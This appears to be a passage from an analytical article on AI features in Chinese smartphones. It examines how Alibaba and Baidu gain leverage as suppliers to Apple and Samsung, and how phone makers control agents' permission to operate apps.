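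Industry forecasts of "AI phones" are weak evidence of whether the partnerships increase sales. *AI 스마트폰 경쟁, 이제는 '모델' 아닌 '권한' 싸움* (2026), an article in the Korean technology newspaper 전자신문, reports that phones with generative AI are expected to make up more than half of all shipments. That will happen if phone makers put AI on most new models, even if no customer asks for it.

Apple's release in China will also give many people a reason to keep their phones, because almost 95 million iPhones there can run the new features after a free update. Only people with older iPhones or another company's phone would have to buy a new iPhone to get them. Even a modest number of these buyers would matter, since one million extra iPhones in a quarter would raise Apple's shipments in China by about a tenth.

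Apple or a Chinese mobile network could measure the effect by comparing owners of the iPhone 15 and the iPhone 15 Pro, which went on sale together in 2023. Only the Pro can run Apple Intelligence, so if AI sells phones, iPhone 15 owners should start to replace their phones faster after the December release, while Pro owners should not. Comparing each group with its own behavior before December would account for the possibility that Pro buyers have always upgraded sooner. Total iPhone sales will be much harder to interpret, because Apple has just introduced its first folding phone and memory prices are still rising.

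China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reports that experts expect the release, with around 18 new features, to put more pressure on other phone makers. Buyers may eventually expect AI on any expensive phone, as they do a good camera. They would then rarely choose a phone for its AI but might reject one without it. This could make Jie's claim true, though the sales figures for 2026 don't yet support it.

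### How a supplier gains leverage

A supplier has leverage over a phone maker when the phone maker would lose more than the supplier from ending the partnership. Apple did well in China without Qwen, so Alibaba starts with little leverage. But removing a feature people use every day usually causes more trouble than never offering it, and Apple's design gives people several reasons to become attached to Qwen in particular.

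Apple shows Qwen's name to users, so if Apple switched to ByteDance's Doubao, people who liked Qwen's answers would know which model had been replaced and could open the Qwen app instead. If they had signed in with a Qwen account, their chat history would stay with Alibaba, which could still contact them.

Replacing Qwen might also mean more paperwork, because the iPhones' network access permits now list Alibaba's models. If the industry ministry treats a replacement the same way, Apple would have to renew the permit for every supported iPhone again. Another large Chinese supplier would probably already have a registered model, so Apple would not have to wait for registration.

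If Alibaba does supply the content filter, the filter could give it more leverage over Apple than Qwen does. Losing Qwen would cut some optional features, but without an approved filter Apple might also have to switch off its own models in China, including those for translation and summaries, until it found a replacement. Few iPhone owners will know that the filter exists, so Alibaba gains no popularity from it.

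Suppose that in 2028 Alibaba asked Apple to let Qwen's answers on the iPhone include links to products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Apple could agree, refuse and risk losing Qwen, or invite another supplier to compete. Apple could easily refuse if 2% of iPhone owners used Qwen, but if half used it daily and Alibaba also maintained the filter, Apple would probably want replacements for both before it refused.

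Baidu has less influence over Galaxy owners, who rarely see its name. Its leverage over Samsung comes from its search engine, which has few good substitutes in China.

### Agents and the permission to use apps

Suppliers could gain much more influence as phones move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent can carry out a task in an app through a connection that the app's developer provides for the purpose, or it can operate the app as a person would, by reading the screen and simulating taps.

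Suppose a woman in Chengdu asks her phone to book the cheapest train to Chongqing on Friday morning. An agent that operates the ticket app for her has to open it, read the list of trains, compare the prices, choose a train and enter her name. It should then stop so she can check the booking and approve the payment. This doesn't require an especially good language model, but the agent needs access to the app's screen and buttons.

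Phone operating systems normally keep apps apart, so that a game can't read someone's bank balance or press the button that sends a payment. Android lets users give apps for people with disabilities some access to other apps, for example to read the screen aloud. A phone maker can also build deeper access into the system for an assistant it chooses. Apple doesn't give other companies' apps general control of the iPhone, so however capable Qwen becomes, it can only explain how to buy the ticket unless Apple or the ticket app's developer lets it do more.

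The Korean newspaper 전자신문 reports that people in the industry now consider system permissions, connected services and users' trust more important than the quality of the model. They see the CAC's registrations of July 2026 as a sign of a shift from conversational AI to AI that carries out tasks. The registrations are weak evidence of such a shift, since they covered on-device AI in general, including ordinary writing and translation tools. But it makes sense to rank model quality lower, because several Chinese companies now have models good enough to find a button on a screen, while only the phone maker can grant full access to the phone.

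ByteDance obtained system-level access by working with the phone maker ZTE. In December 2025, it released a preview of a Doubao assistant on the M153, a 3,499-yuan phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. The access ZTE granted let the assistant open apps and tap through them for the owner. Within days, people reported problems with their WeChat accounts after using it, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. It then also restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games.

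The Nubia phone shows that the phone maker's permission isn't always enough for an AI agent to operate apps. ByteDance had the model and ZTE controlled the phone, but Tencent could still detect and restrict automated use of WeChat. App developers have good reasons to do this. An agent could send money to the wrong person, and even one that works well could keep users from seeing advertisements or browsing in the app. Nubia is a small brand with much to gain from a striking new feature, so it could give ByteDance more control than Apple or Samsung would.

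Alibaba doesn't face this obstacle with its own services, and it doesn't need Apple's permission to operate them from its own app. In January 2026, it connected the Qwen app to its shopping, payment, map and travel services, so that people could order food or book a trip within a conversation. An iPhone owner could ask Siri for restaurant suggestions, receive an answer from Qwen, find the same conversation in the Qwen app and order dinner there. Alibaba would then receive an order from a customer Apple had supplied.

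The company whose agent receives a user's request can often decide which shop gets the business. If someone asks Alibaba's agent for a coffee without naming a delivery service, Alibaba has an obvious reason to use its own. A phone maker that keeps this role for its own assistant can let users choose, or charge the shops for orders. This helps explain why, according to *Xiaomi and Huawei turn phone AI into a system-level fight* (Liang, 2026), Apple, Google and Samsung are pursuing different routes to become the starting point for agents.

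Apple has moved cautiously so far. Ternus said in November that Siri still mainly responds to commands, that Apple saw opportunities to gradually extend what it does, and that protecting users' data mattered most. Samsung has gone further in China but has kept its own Bixby as the assistant, though it buys much of the AI behind it.

### What limits the suppliers' power

Apple still controls most of what matters on the iPhone. Its software determines when to offer a question to Qwen, its own models would keep working without Alibaba's cloud, and it doesn't have to give Qwen access to other apps. Like Samsung, it could also sign up more than one large-model supplier, which would give users a choice of chatbots and make each supplier easier to replace. Apple showed that it will turn a supplier down when it passed over Baidu for the main role.

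Alibaba also has much to lose. It gains up to 950,000 users for every 1% of capable iPhones whose owners turn on Qwen, and many of these users can afford expensive phones and are attractive customers for its shops. In July, Alibaba said Qwen would also be part of Apple Intelligence on the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. Alibaba could lose its place on all these devices in a dispute over the iPhone, and a competitor such as ByteDance would gladly take it.

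Apple depends far less on Alibaba than on some hardware suppliers. It said in its June filing that it buys certain components from a single source or a few sources, and that it may not always obtain enough of them. Apple can't make an iPhone without memory chips, but it could still sell the phone without Qwen, as it did throughout its record year. However, a phone maker can stock up on chips before a dispute, which it can't do with answers from Alibaba's data center.

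About 17% of Apple's revenue came from Greater China in fiscal 2026. If Apple comes to need AI features to sell expensive phones there, any company that can interrupt those features will have some influence over part of that revenue. Apple could reduce this risk by testing a second supplier's model before it needs one and by learning to maintain the content filter itself.

Samsung has less to lose in China. It shipped 62.8 million phones worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and even the highest possible estimate for China, 2.0 million phones in the third quarter, is only about 3% of that. Losing Baidu as a partner would hardly affect Samsung as a whole. But Samsung's phones also bring Baidu few users, so Samsung has little bargaining power. If Baidu demanded more money or gave less attention to Samsung's features, Samsung could turn to its other Chinese suppliers, but it would have trouble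 getting better terms from any of them.
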